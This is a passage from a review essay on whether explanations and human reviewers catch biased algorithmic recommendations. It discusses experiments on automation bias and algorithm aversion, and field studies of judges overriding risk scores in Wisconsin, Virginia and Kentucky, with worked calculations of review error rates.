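More reading would not necessarily solve this. Written explanations held people's attention for about four times as long as no explanation, and when the model disagreed with people's first choice, their odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high. But among people without experience of AI, those who read the text switched to the model's answer in 77% of cases when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. The text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. Spillner and colleagues did not test biased recommendations specifically, but a fluent explanation for a discriminatory recommendation could be similarly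 persuasive.

Inattention may also help explain why so few people noticed the bias in a hiring experiment. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) had people choose between pairs of job candidates with the help of a supposed AI assistant that actually followed a fixed rule. When a man and a woman competed, it always recommended the man to some participants and the woman to others. Half the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that the assistant would have preferred candidate B if B's education had been better. This was false because the assistant had decided by gender.

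Of the 294 participants in the analysis, only eight mentioned any systematic bias when asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool. The question was optional and open-ended, so others may have suspected bias without reporting it. The groups followed between 63% and 75% of the recommendations on average, and the explanations made no significant difference. Even a careful reader would have learned nothing about gender from the explanations, which partly accounts for the low detection rate.

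Surprisingly, when participants chose between new candidates without the assistant, those who had seen no explanations now leaned towards the gender it had favoured, while those who had seen explanations leaned the other way. Kuhl and Bush suggest that explanations made people react against the tool, perhaps because they sensed its bias without being able to name it.

That account is speculative. The researchers had predicted that participants would move towards the assistant's bias, and this part of their analysis used the 130 participants who had judged equally qualified candidates both before and after using the assistant. The account also fits poorly with the rental experiment, which found no lasting effect. Even if the reversal is real, people are not deciding more fairly if they start to favour women because a tool favoured men.

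Inattention can't explain all the results in this field. The chart in the loan experiment reduced the approval of women, and the highlights made the model of occupations seem less fair, so at least some participants must have looked at them. A quick look may be enough to notice a gendered word or count the negative bars, but not to work out whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

Explanations also brought no significant gain in accuracy in most experiments, according to a 2022 meta-study by Schemmer and colleagues that Schoeffer and colleagues cite. There are exceptions, such as a study in which explanations greatly improved people's ability to detect deception. But accuracy can also rise just because people follow a good model more often. A person who is right 60% of the time can gain 20 percentage points by copying a model that is right 80% of the time, but they will also copy all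 of its unfair mistakes.

### Explaining the bias instead of the prediction

The explanations discussed so far described why a model made a prediction, and people had to work out for themselves whether the prediction was biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested charts that show the bias itself. A line marks how strongly the model as a whole favours one ethnic group, and bars show how much each input contributes to that bias.

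In the experiment, 48 lay people in the United States decided whether to grant parole based on criminal records from the COMPAS data. The researchers had copied the records across ethnic groups and sexes so that every group had the same histories and the same rate of reoffending. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with both recommendations and bias charts. The order of these conditions varied between participants.

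The recommendations did not come from a real model. The researchers balanced them so that they were right half the time in every group, and used random numbers to generate the charts, half showing high bias and half showing low bias. This gave them close control, but it also meant that a chart contained no information about whether the recommendation beside it was wrong.

Daish and colleagues measured unfairness as the absolute difference between a participant's accuracy for one group and for the other. It fell sharply from one condition to the next, by ethnicity and by sex:

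| Condition | Decisions | Gap by ethnicity | Gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 28 points |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 20 points |
| AI recommendations and bias charts | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

The last column, which is not from the study, shows a serious problem with this result. Participants made only eight decisions alone, or four for each ethnic group, so a single extra mistake created a gap of 25 points. With bias charts they made 16 decisions for each group, and one extra mistake created a gap of about 6 points. Small samples therefore produce large gaps even when someone has no bias. If a person is right with probability p and makes n decisions for each group, the average gap from chance alone is approximately

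√(2/π) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Participants were correct about 60% of the time in every condition. Putting p = 0.6 and n = 4, 8 and 16 into the formula gives the figures in the last column. The observed gaps are no larger than these figures, so unprejudiced participants could have produced the whole pattern.

Daish and colleagues report that the differing numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation they ran before the study, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula. They reasonably used absolute gaps to prevent one participant's bias against a group from cancelling out another's bias in its favour. They could have done so without creating this problem by giving every condition the same number of decisions.

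The paper's own abstract describes the improvement over AI recommendations without charts as marginal. The charts also lowered the system's usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. When asked what a chart showed, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time. Warning people about bias where they make decisions is still sensible. The loan experiment offers some support for it, but the parole experiment adds little.

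### Would professionals do better?

These participants were all lay people who worked online for a small payment. Loan officers know more about lending and might see at once that attending a women's college is no reason to expect late payment. They also have more to lose from a discriminatory decision. But they handle many more cases, often under time pressure, and may give each explanation even less attention.

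The experiments therefore cannot show how large the effects would be in a bank or a court. Measuring that would require professionals to judge the same biased recommendations with and without explanations. A European experiment on human review recruited hiring and bank staff, but it mainly tested whether they would correct a discriminatory system at all.

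## Can a human reviewer catch unjust recommendations?

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must consider each recommendation before it takes effect. This review is a second test after the model, and like any test it has error rates. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing 1,000 loan applicants, 100 of them wrongly because they would have repaid. A reviewer reads every file and reverses 40% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the sound ones.

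| | Wrong refusals | Sound refusals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer reverses | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Still refused | 60 | 855 | 915 |

The reviewer approves 40 people who should have had a loan and misses the other 60. The reviewer also approves 45 people who will default, so more than half of the reversals are mistakes. The bank's wrong decisions rise from 100 to 105.

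This reviewer is not careless, since a wrong refusal is eight times as likely to be reversed as a sound one. The trouble is that sound refusals are nine times as common. Let w be the share of refusals that are wrong, h the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer reverses, and a the share of sound refusals that the reviewer reverses. Review lowers the total number of errors only if

h ÷ a > (1 − w) ÷ w

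With w at 10%, the right-hand side is 9. If the bank improves its model until only 2% of refusals are wrong, the right-hand side rises to 49. The reviewer of a better model must therefore be much more discerning, or review will make the results worse.

The total treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they may not be. This review is still worth having if refusing a good payer is more than 1.125 times (45 ÷ 40) as bad as lending to a defaulter. That is easy to believe for a bank that can absorb a few losses, but less obvious when there is one vacancy or a fixed budget, because accepting the wrong person then means somebody else goes without.

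A reviewer can also introduce an injustice that averages don't show. Suppose the 100 wrong refusals fall equally on two groups, 50 in each, but the reviewer corrects 30 in Group A and 10 in Group B. That leaves 20 wrong refusals in Group A and 40 in Group B. If each group contains 400 people who would repay, the review changes the false positive rate from 12.5% in both groups to 5% in Group A and 10% in Group B. This gap can arise without any hostility, for example if people in Group A more often send in documents that reveal a mistake.

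### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Psychologists have described several habits that would produce error rates like these. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one should not, and it lowers the share of wrong refusals a reviewer catches. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a loan officer might uphold a refusal even though the file contains proof that the applicant has repaid the debt.

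In one of Green's examples, London police testing live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. The officers' job was to check the system, and they had no orders to follow it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when one should follow it, and it makes a reviewer reverse more refusals that were sound. Research has found that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

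These findings are compatible if the stronger tendency depends on the circumstances. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) points to the type of task and the level of automation, and cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely more on the system. It also cites evidence that people rely on the system less blindly when they have to answer for their decisions. *Computer Says No* (2021) offers a plausible explanation, that people who feel accountable examine a decision more thoroughly and use more information.

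Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. It is the habit most likely to create a gap between groups, because the reviewer checks the model's judgements of some people more critically than its judgements of others. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc as among the closest to its own. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested selective adherence using predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Participants showed no sign of automation bias, since they did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. However, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority,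 whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A later experiment by the same researchers with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern, so it may depend on who is judging and in what climate.

### A test with hiring and banking staff

Gaudeul and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran a large experiment with professionals who make such decisions. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To simulate a job, each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 experimental units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

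The researchers then trained models to predict who would be in the top 30% at each task. Their "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. Their "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The advice consisted of an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic, based on LIME weights. For example, a participant might see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers told participants whether their model used gender and nationality, and warned those with the generic model that relying on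 it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen solved more sums or repaid more of the loan.

Staff were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever model they had, but those with a model earned no more than those without one.

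Despite this, the advice changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men with similar profiles. This preference disappeared among those advised by the fair model, while those advised by the generic model favoured men. Professionals who decided alone also favoured Germans. The fair model did not reduce that bias, and professionals advised by the generic model discriminated against Italians as well.

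People could largely ignore the advice and still reverse their bias if their original preference was small. For example, if participants without advice would choose the woman in 52 of 100 mixed pairs (an invented figure), switching to the man in four of those pairs would bring the number down to 48. A model can therefore shift the pattern of decisions across an organisation even though each member of staff feels free to disregard it and mostly does.

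Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias, and that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. The low compliance supports the claim of algorithm aversion. It is less clear that people were following their own preferences when they overrode the model, because in the study's own analysis participants' stated preferences affected choices by about the same amount with the fair model, the generic model and no model. This result also counts against the researchers' initial worry that staff might use fair advice as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely.

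The experiment is much better evidence about review than about explanation, because everyone who saw the advice also saw the LIME grades. The grades may have helped people resist the generic model, encouraged them to follow it, or made no difference.

The fair models were also fair only in that they omitted two inputs. The researchers tried to correct for gender and nationality bias with a standard toolkit but could not get satisfactory results on both together. If income partly stood in for gender, the display would still have shown gender as irrelevant. Participants also earned more by following the generic model, so those who refused to discriminate could lose money, although average earnings were only about €4 to €6. A loan officer may well face a similar incentive from a bonus that depends on repayments.

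### People given a risk score

In the hiring and lending experiment, the bias came partly from the model. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, show that people can also respond with bias to a score that leaves out race. They built a score for US criminal defendants from the records of 47,141 people released before trial. It used age, type of offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and missed hearings to predict whether a defendant would miss a hearing or be arrested again. It was about as accurate as scores that courts use, with an AUC of 0.67.

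They then recruited 554 lay people online, each of whom estimated the risk for 25 defendants. Everyone saw a short profile that included the defendant's race and gender, and one group also saw the score. Participants earned more for accurate estimates, according to the formula

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 50% always earns 0.75, and a confident estimate earns more if it is right and less if it is wrong.

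Participants who saw the score were less accurate than the score itself, but that comparison doesn't show whether seeing it made them more or less accurate. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a second experiment by Green and Chen, covering both defendants and loan applicants. In it, almost every way of presenting the score made people more accurate than they were without it. A score can therefore improve people's judgement even if they would be even more accurate by copying it.

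Whether this supports human review depends on what the review replaces. A court might gain accuracy by giving scores to judges who previously decided unaided, but a bank might lose some by adding a reviewer to an automatic system.

The racial results are more troubling. To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen calculated its influence for each defendant as

influence = (t − c) ÷ (r − c)

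where c is the average estimate of people who did not see the score, t the average of people who did, and r the score. If people without the score say 30%, the score says 50% and people with it say 40%, the influence is 0.5. When the score suggested a higher risk than people would otherwise have assumed, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for White ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the score when the defendant was Black. The score had no access to race, so auditing it alone would have missed both effects.

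In every version of the second experiment, participants could not tell how accurate the score was or how accurate they were themselves, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. If a reviewer is as likely to reverse a sound refusal as a wrong one, h equals a, and review reduces errors only if more than half of the refusals are wrong.

Green and Chen stress that these participants were lay people estimating risk from short profiles. Judges or loan officers might behave differently. The results from professionals in Italy and Germany are some evidence that experience does not solve the problem, but their task was different. Results from courts and child welfare offices are mixed.

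Judges have to weigh the risk of releasing a defendant against other aims, such as the defendant's liberty. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) raise the possibility that a score for risk alone may also lead judges to give risk more weight. Green reports that experiments with judges, law students and lay people suggest this happens, and that people do not notice it. If so, someone can follow a perfectly accurate score and still decide less justly.

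### The case against relying on reviewers

Green uses this research to criticise law and policy on human oversight of government algorithms. He surveyed 41 documents, including laws, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for particular tools. He classifies 20 as restricting decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 as emphasising that staff may use their discretion, and seven as calling for meaningful human input. His first objection is that most evidence suggests people cannot do what any of these rules expect.

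He attributes this partly to the task itself. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether someone else's prediction is right can be harder than making one's own. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

His second objection is that rules requiring a reviewer make it easier to adopt a bad system, because the reviewer is supposed to catch its mistakes, and shift the blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. This objection would hold even if reviewers were quite good at catching mistakes. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

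In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, 96 of every 100 matches are false. A reviewer who rejected 90% of the false matches and kept every true one would still pass on about ten innocent people and four correct matches. No realistic reviewer could make that system safe, and buying it was not the officers' decision.

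Green finds a related contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion as a safeguard and upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and its use then needs a better defence than the presence of a judge.

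Green would keep human review, but he proposes that an agency justify its system in writing before using it. His proposal would forbid some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision calls for and how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning how well it has done in rigorous, open tests relative to the stakes.

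| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mainly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Wherever people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test how they perform together, first in experiments with lay people and then with its own staff. After adoption, it would keep monitoring overrides for problems such as racial disparities. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for this is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

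Requiring evidence that a safeguard works is hard to oppose, because a bank cannot know whether a reviewer helps without estimating how many wrong refusals and how many sound ones the reviewer reverses. The proposal's weakness is that it defaults to human decision-making, and people discriminate too. The hiring and banking staff favoured one gender when deciding alone and stopped when they had a fair model. An agency that waited years for a suitable study would keep its old biases in the meantime. Green answers that agencies can reject an algorithm and still pursue other reforms, which is true, but they may not do so.

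Another reply is that correcting errors is only one purpose of review. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the European AI Act, finds three claims about human oversight in the literature: that it can reduce bias and error, that it makes a person answerable where a machine cannot be, and that it brings empathy and attention to individual circumstances.

Green's evidence mostly concerns the first claim. His argument about scapegoats is a good answer to the second, at least when the answerable person is a junior officer. The third has hardly been tested. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models the same information as their participants, and Green and Chen's participants saw little beyond the information used to calculate the score. Under those conditions, a reviewer can only try to predict better than the model. A reviewer who learned of the refused woman's stay in hospital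 would have information that the model lacked.

Green's criticism is also narrow, because he uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result. The evidence against individual reviewers does not count against public approval, outcome audits or bans, which are also sociotechnical responses.

### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves decisions rather than a formality. That is the right standard, but it leaves open how to meet it. The experiments and interviews suggest that reviewers most need information, time, authority and feedback.

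The most valuable information for a reviewer is whatever the model lacked. A reviewer who sees only the applicant's file and the score can add little, but a phone call to the applicant might bring up the hospital stay, or reveal that the bankruptcy on file belongs to somebody else. Green also mentions evidence that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice can improve the result. This fits the apartment experiments, where people who first wrote down their own estimates were no longer misled by a visible formula.

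If checking a refusal properly takes 20 minutes, checking 1,000 takes about 333 hours, or nine weeks of one person's work. With a tenth of that time, the reviewer can spend two minutes on each file or check 100 of them properly. A random 100 would contain only about ten wrong refusals, so a bank short of staff would do better to choose cases where an error is more likely, such as those where the applicant has disputed the data.

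Reviewers have authority only if they are free to override the model as well as technically able to. The EDPS's conditions, as summarised in Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), include that staff can act independently without fear of repercussions. In practice, staff may not act this independently. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. These participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing it.

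The same participants complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. In lending, a reviewer who approves a defaulter will hear about it within months, but one who upholds the refusal of a good payer will never find out. Reviewers who learn from this feedback will probably reverse fewer refusals, including wrong ones. A bank could counter this by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse and telling reviewers which of them repaid, although it would lose some money on these loans.

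Feedback on individual cases would still not reveal discrimination. In the example with two groups, if the 45 mistaken reversals are split about evenly between them, the bank's records would show about 53 reversals in Group A and 32 in Group B. The bank can use this difference to decide where to investigate, but it does not prove injustice, since one group may have had more errors to correct.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, similarly conclude that automation bias can rarely be proved from a single decision. They suggest that experts could examine records of many decisions, including time stamps that show how long each one took. They also point out that responsibility for the causes is divided. The developer controls the interface and instructions, while the organisation using the system controls workload, training and the working environment. Yet the European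 AI Act mentions automation bias only in its duties for developers.

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can go too far and lead staff to discount good advice. A society might accept some extra human errors to keep humans making the decisions, but the people who suffer those errors are often not the ones who chose to accept them.

### Reviewers and the people around them

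Most of these conditions concern a single reviewer working alone. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on these individual conditions. Drawing on research on organisations, Banks treats expertise as something professionals produce by working with others, rather than as knowledge each of them holds. If that is right, even experienced staff can become worse at spotting bad recommendations once they stop talking to each other.

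Banks thinks AI may have this effect. A precise score looks certain, so a loan officer who would once have asked a colleague about a doubtful case no longer does. Relationships with developers matter too. Staff know which entries in a file tend to be unreliable, so they can help correct the data and monitor the model. Developers who study how the office actually works can design a system that staff can question.

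The essay reports no experiment, and nobody has shown that banks whose staff consult each other more reverse more wrong refusals. It does explain the role of relationships in oversight, which the experiments leave out, since their participants worked alone, could not ask anyone about a case, and never met the people they judged. Banks includes the relationship between staff and the people they judge among those that shape oversight.

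## What happened when judges and caseworkers could override a risk score?

Researchers have also studied real decisions about bail, sentences and reports of child neglect, in which an official saw a risk score and could override it. These studies avoid the main weakness of online experiments, which is that participants' answers don't affect what happens to a real person. But it is often unclear whether an official who overrode a score made a mistake.

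### Unseen outcomes and other aims

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and detains 30. If 14 of the 70 miss a hearing or commit a new crime, the judge misjudged those 14. But nobody can observe how the other 30 would have behaved, so the judge may have detained anywhere from none to all of them needlessly. An analyst could assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this assumption leaves out anything the judge noticed that isn't in the records, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse.

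Officials also have aims other than prediction. A judge who gives a high-risk defendant a short sentence may have forecast the risk correctly and decided that the crime did not deserve more. The law sometimes rules out such reasons in bail decisions, but judges may still have private reasons. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that they returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the judges had probably not become better at using the score.

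Both obstacles affect the simulations that first raised hopes for risk scores. In the best-known simulation, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or detention by up to 41.9%, if it made the release decisions. They tried to account for outcomes they couldn't observe, for instance by using the fact that lenient and strict judges received similar cases. In real courts, however, judges make the decisions, so the gains depend on how they use the score.

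### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of such a score in a working court. After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either demands cash bail or accepts a signature bond, a signed promise to return. Court staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. It showed the defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history used to calculate the scores. In all cases, the judge had a police officer's account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

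The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year of a 30-month trial. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with a printout. That sounds like considerable influence, but the match was already 69.9% in cases without one. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who saw the score, but it belongs to the cases without it.)

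The counts below, from Imai and colleagues, show how a trial can get around unseen outcomes.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, then missed a hearing | 218 (23.12%) | 221 (23.31%) |
| Signature bond, missed no hearing | 487 (51.64%) | 484 (51.05%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |

The judge makes an error by accepting a signature bond from someone who then misses a hearing, or by demanding cash from someone who would have come back anyway. The table shows errors of the former kind directly. It cannot show how often the judge demanded cash needlessly, but it does show how much that changed. Let p be the share of all defendants who would miss no hearing if released on a signature bond. A case number has nothing to do with a defendant's behaviour, so p should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Some of these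 people got a signature bond and the rest had to find cash, so

needless cash bail = p − (share of cases with a signature bond and no missed hearing)

The rate of needless cash bail is p − 51.64% without the score and p − 51.05% with it, so it rose by 0.59 percentage points whatever the value of p. Visible errors also rose by 0.19 points, so the total error rate was 0.78 points higher with the score.

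A difference that small could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement when they counted new crimes or new violent crimes instead of missed hearings. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the result holds for each race and gender. But a rough calculation from these counts, not taken from the study, gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, or about 10 within one racial group. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but it could have missed a modest improvement, or a modest harm to one group. It may also understate the effect, because a judge who learns from the printouts which factors improve a score can use that knowledge in odd-numbered cases.

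Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men. This was the only hint of a difference between groups.

The recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. In the cases without a printout, following them would have meant cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, while the judge required it for 25.2%. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the recommendations alone would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made, whether measured by missed hearings or by new violent crimes. Most of the extra errors were needless cash bail. Because no case in the trial was decided by the score alone, they had to calculate the range of error rates consistent with the data.

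This comparison counts both kinds of error equally. A county that considers one new crime worse than several needless impositions of cash bail could still prefer the recommendations, and Imai and colleagues accept that the harshness may be justified if a new crime is harmful enough. When both errors count equally, though, the judge's discretion protected some defendants from needless cash bail.

### Sentencing in Virginia

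In 2002 Virginia introduced a points score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences whose guideline sentence was jail or prison. The state wanted to divert the 25% with the lowest risk to probation or a shorter term. If a defendant scored below the cut-off, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, because the ordinary guideline sentence still complied with the rules.

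Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the risk-score cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were nearly identical, except that only those below it were recommended for diversion. Defendants with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges clearly paid some attention to the recommendations, but they diverted fewer than half of the defendants who received one.

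Stevenson and Doleac measured the score's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after it was introduced. Sentences fell for people with low scores and rose for people with high ones, leaving the average unchanged. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if judges had become better at choosing whom to lock up. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

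Part of the reason was that the score rated young people as riskier because they reoffend more, while judges have long treated youth as grounds for leniency. Relative to older defendants, the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and their sentences by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%.

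If a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same theft, this leniency protected young people from an unjustifiable rule, though it would count as error if only predicting crime mattered. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of the study, describe a trade-off in which following the risk scores strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

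The judges' treatment of race is harder to defend. Statewide, the score had no detectable effect on the gap between Black and White defendants, although it may have moderately widened the gap in sentence length. In the courts where judges responded most to the score, the gap grew. Part of that growth occurred because Black defendants had higher scores on average. The rest occurred because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring White defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

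### Bail in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky could already see a defendant's risk level when a June 2011 reform added a recommendation against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could still set money bail in those cases. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction.

Albright compared defendants below the cut-off for high risk with those above it, before and after the reform. Decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points among those below it. The rise was about as large for people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low-risk without help. The recommendation must therefore have influenced judges in some way other than by informing them about risk. Albright suggests that it protected elected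 judges from some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime, because the legislature would share it.

The reform also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before. In a revised version, Albright (2025) accounts for this and estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The earlier version estimated 50%.

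Kentucky's reform had a large effect, but judges limited it by overriding the tool. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the median judge overruled the lenient default about two-thirds of the time. Release rose by 4 points, but it could have risen by 37 if judges had followed the tool. The Intercept (2020) reported that the early gains had faded by 2016.

White defendants also benefited more than Black defendants. In Albright's 2024 version, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 points for White defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the reform, Black and White defendants with the same score had fared about equally well.

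Most of this new gap came from differences between judges. Judges who saw a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, by about 4 points for every 10-point increase in that share. A judge could therefore treat every defendant in the county alike and still contribute to a statewide racial gap. Nobody could detect this from one judge's whole record. The finding comes from the earlier draft, and the 2025 version has no section on race.

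### The judges who beat the algorithm

Some overrides may be better than the recommendations they replace. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how many judges make such overrides, using 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. By law, bail judges there are supposed to consider only the risk of a missed hearing or a new arrest, so wrong decisions are easier to identify. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

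The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed a hearing or been rearrested if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's rate of defendant misconduct against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the court released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each of a series of risk scores.

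An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than random selection. Among the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% missed a hearing or were arrested again. The estimated rate for all defendants was 14.7%, so the judges' choices about whom to detain were, on average, slightly worse than random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but the standard error on that share is about 6 points, so the true figure could be close to zero. Judges do seem to differ in skill, however. Those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

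The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and both groups gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. They differed in how they used other information, most of which was in a written report. Judges generally based their decisions on this report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant.

- Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports mentioned aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict it.
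- After a different and unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges cut their release rate by 5.6 points over the next few shifts. The better judges hardly changed theirs.
- Weaker judges set money bail more often. The better judges more often required supervision or treatment for addiction.
- In a survey, weaker judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail. The better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

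The better judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who posed the same risk, so accuracy and racial fairness did not conflict, at least in this court.

These comparisons show tendencies, but they don't establish how to override an algorithm well. The better group included every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members may not have beaten the algorithm. The better judges' predictable use of the information in the reports explains almost none of their advantage, and the researchers could not identify what else the judges noticed.

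These results are compatible with the Wisconsin trial, where the recommendations did worse than the judge, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they measured how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested recommendations that also reflected Dane County's choice of how much risk to tolerate. A score can rank people well and still lead to needless bail if the county sets the cut-off too low.

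### How much the scores changed in court

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Another review, of 21 articles, found little evidence that the scores affected racial groups differently, and it also reported a shortage of good studies.

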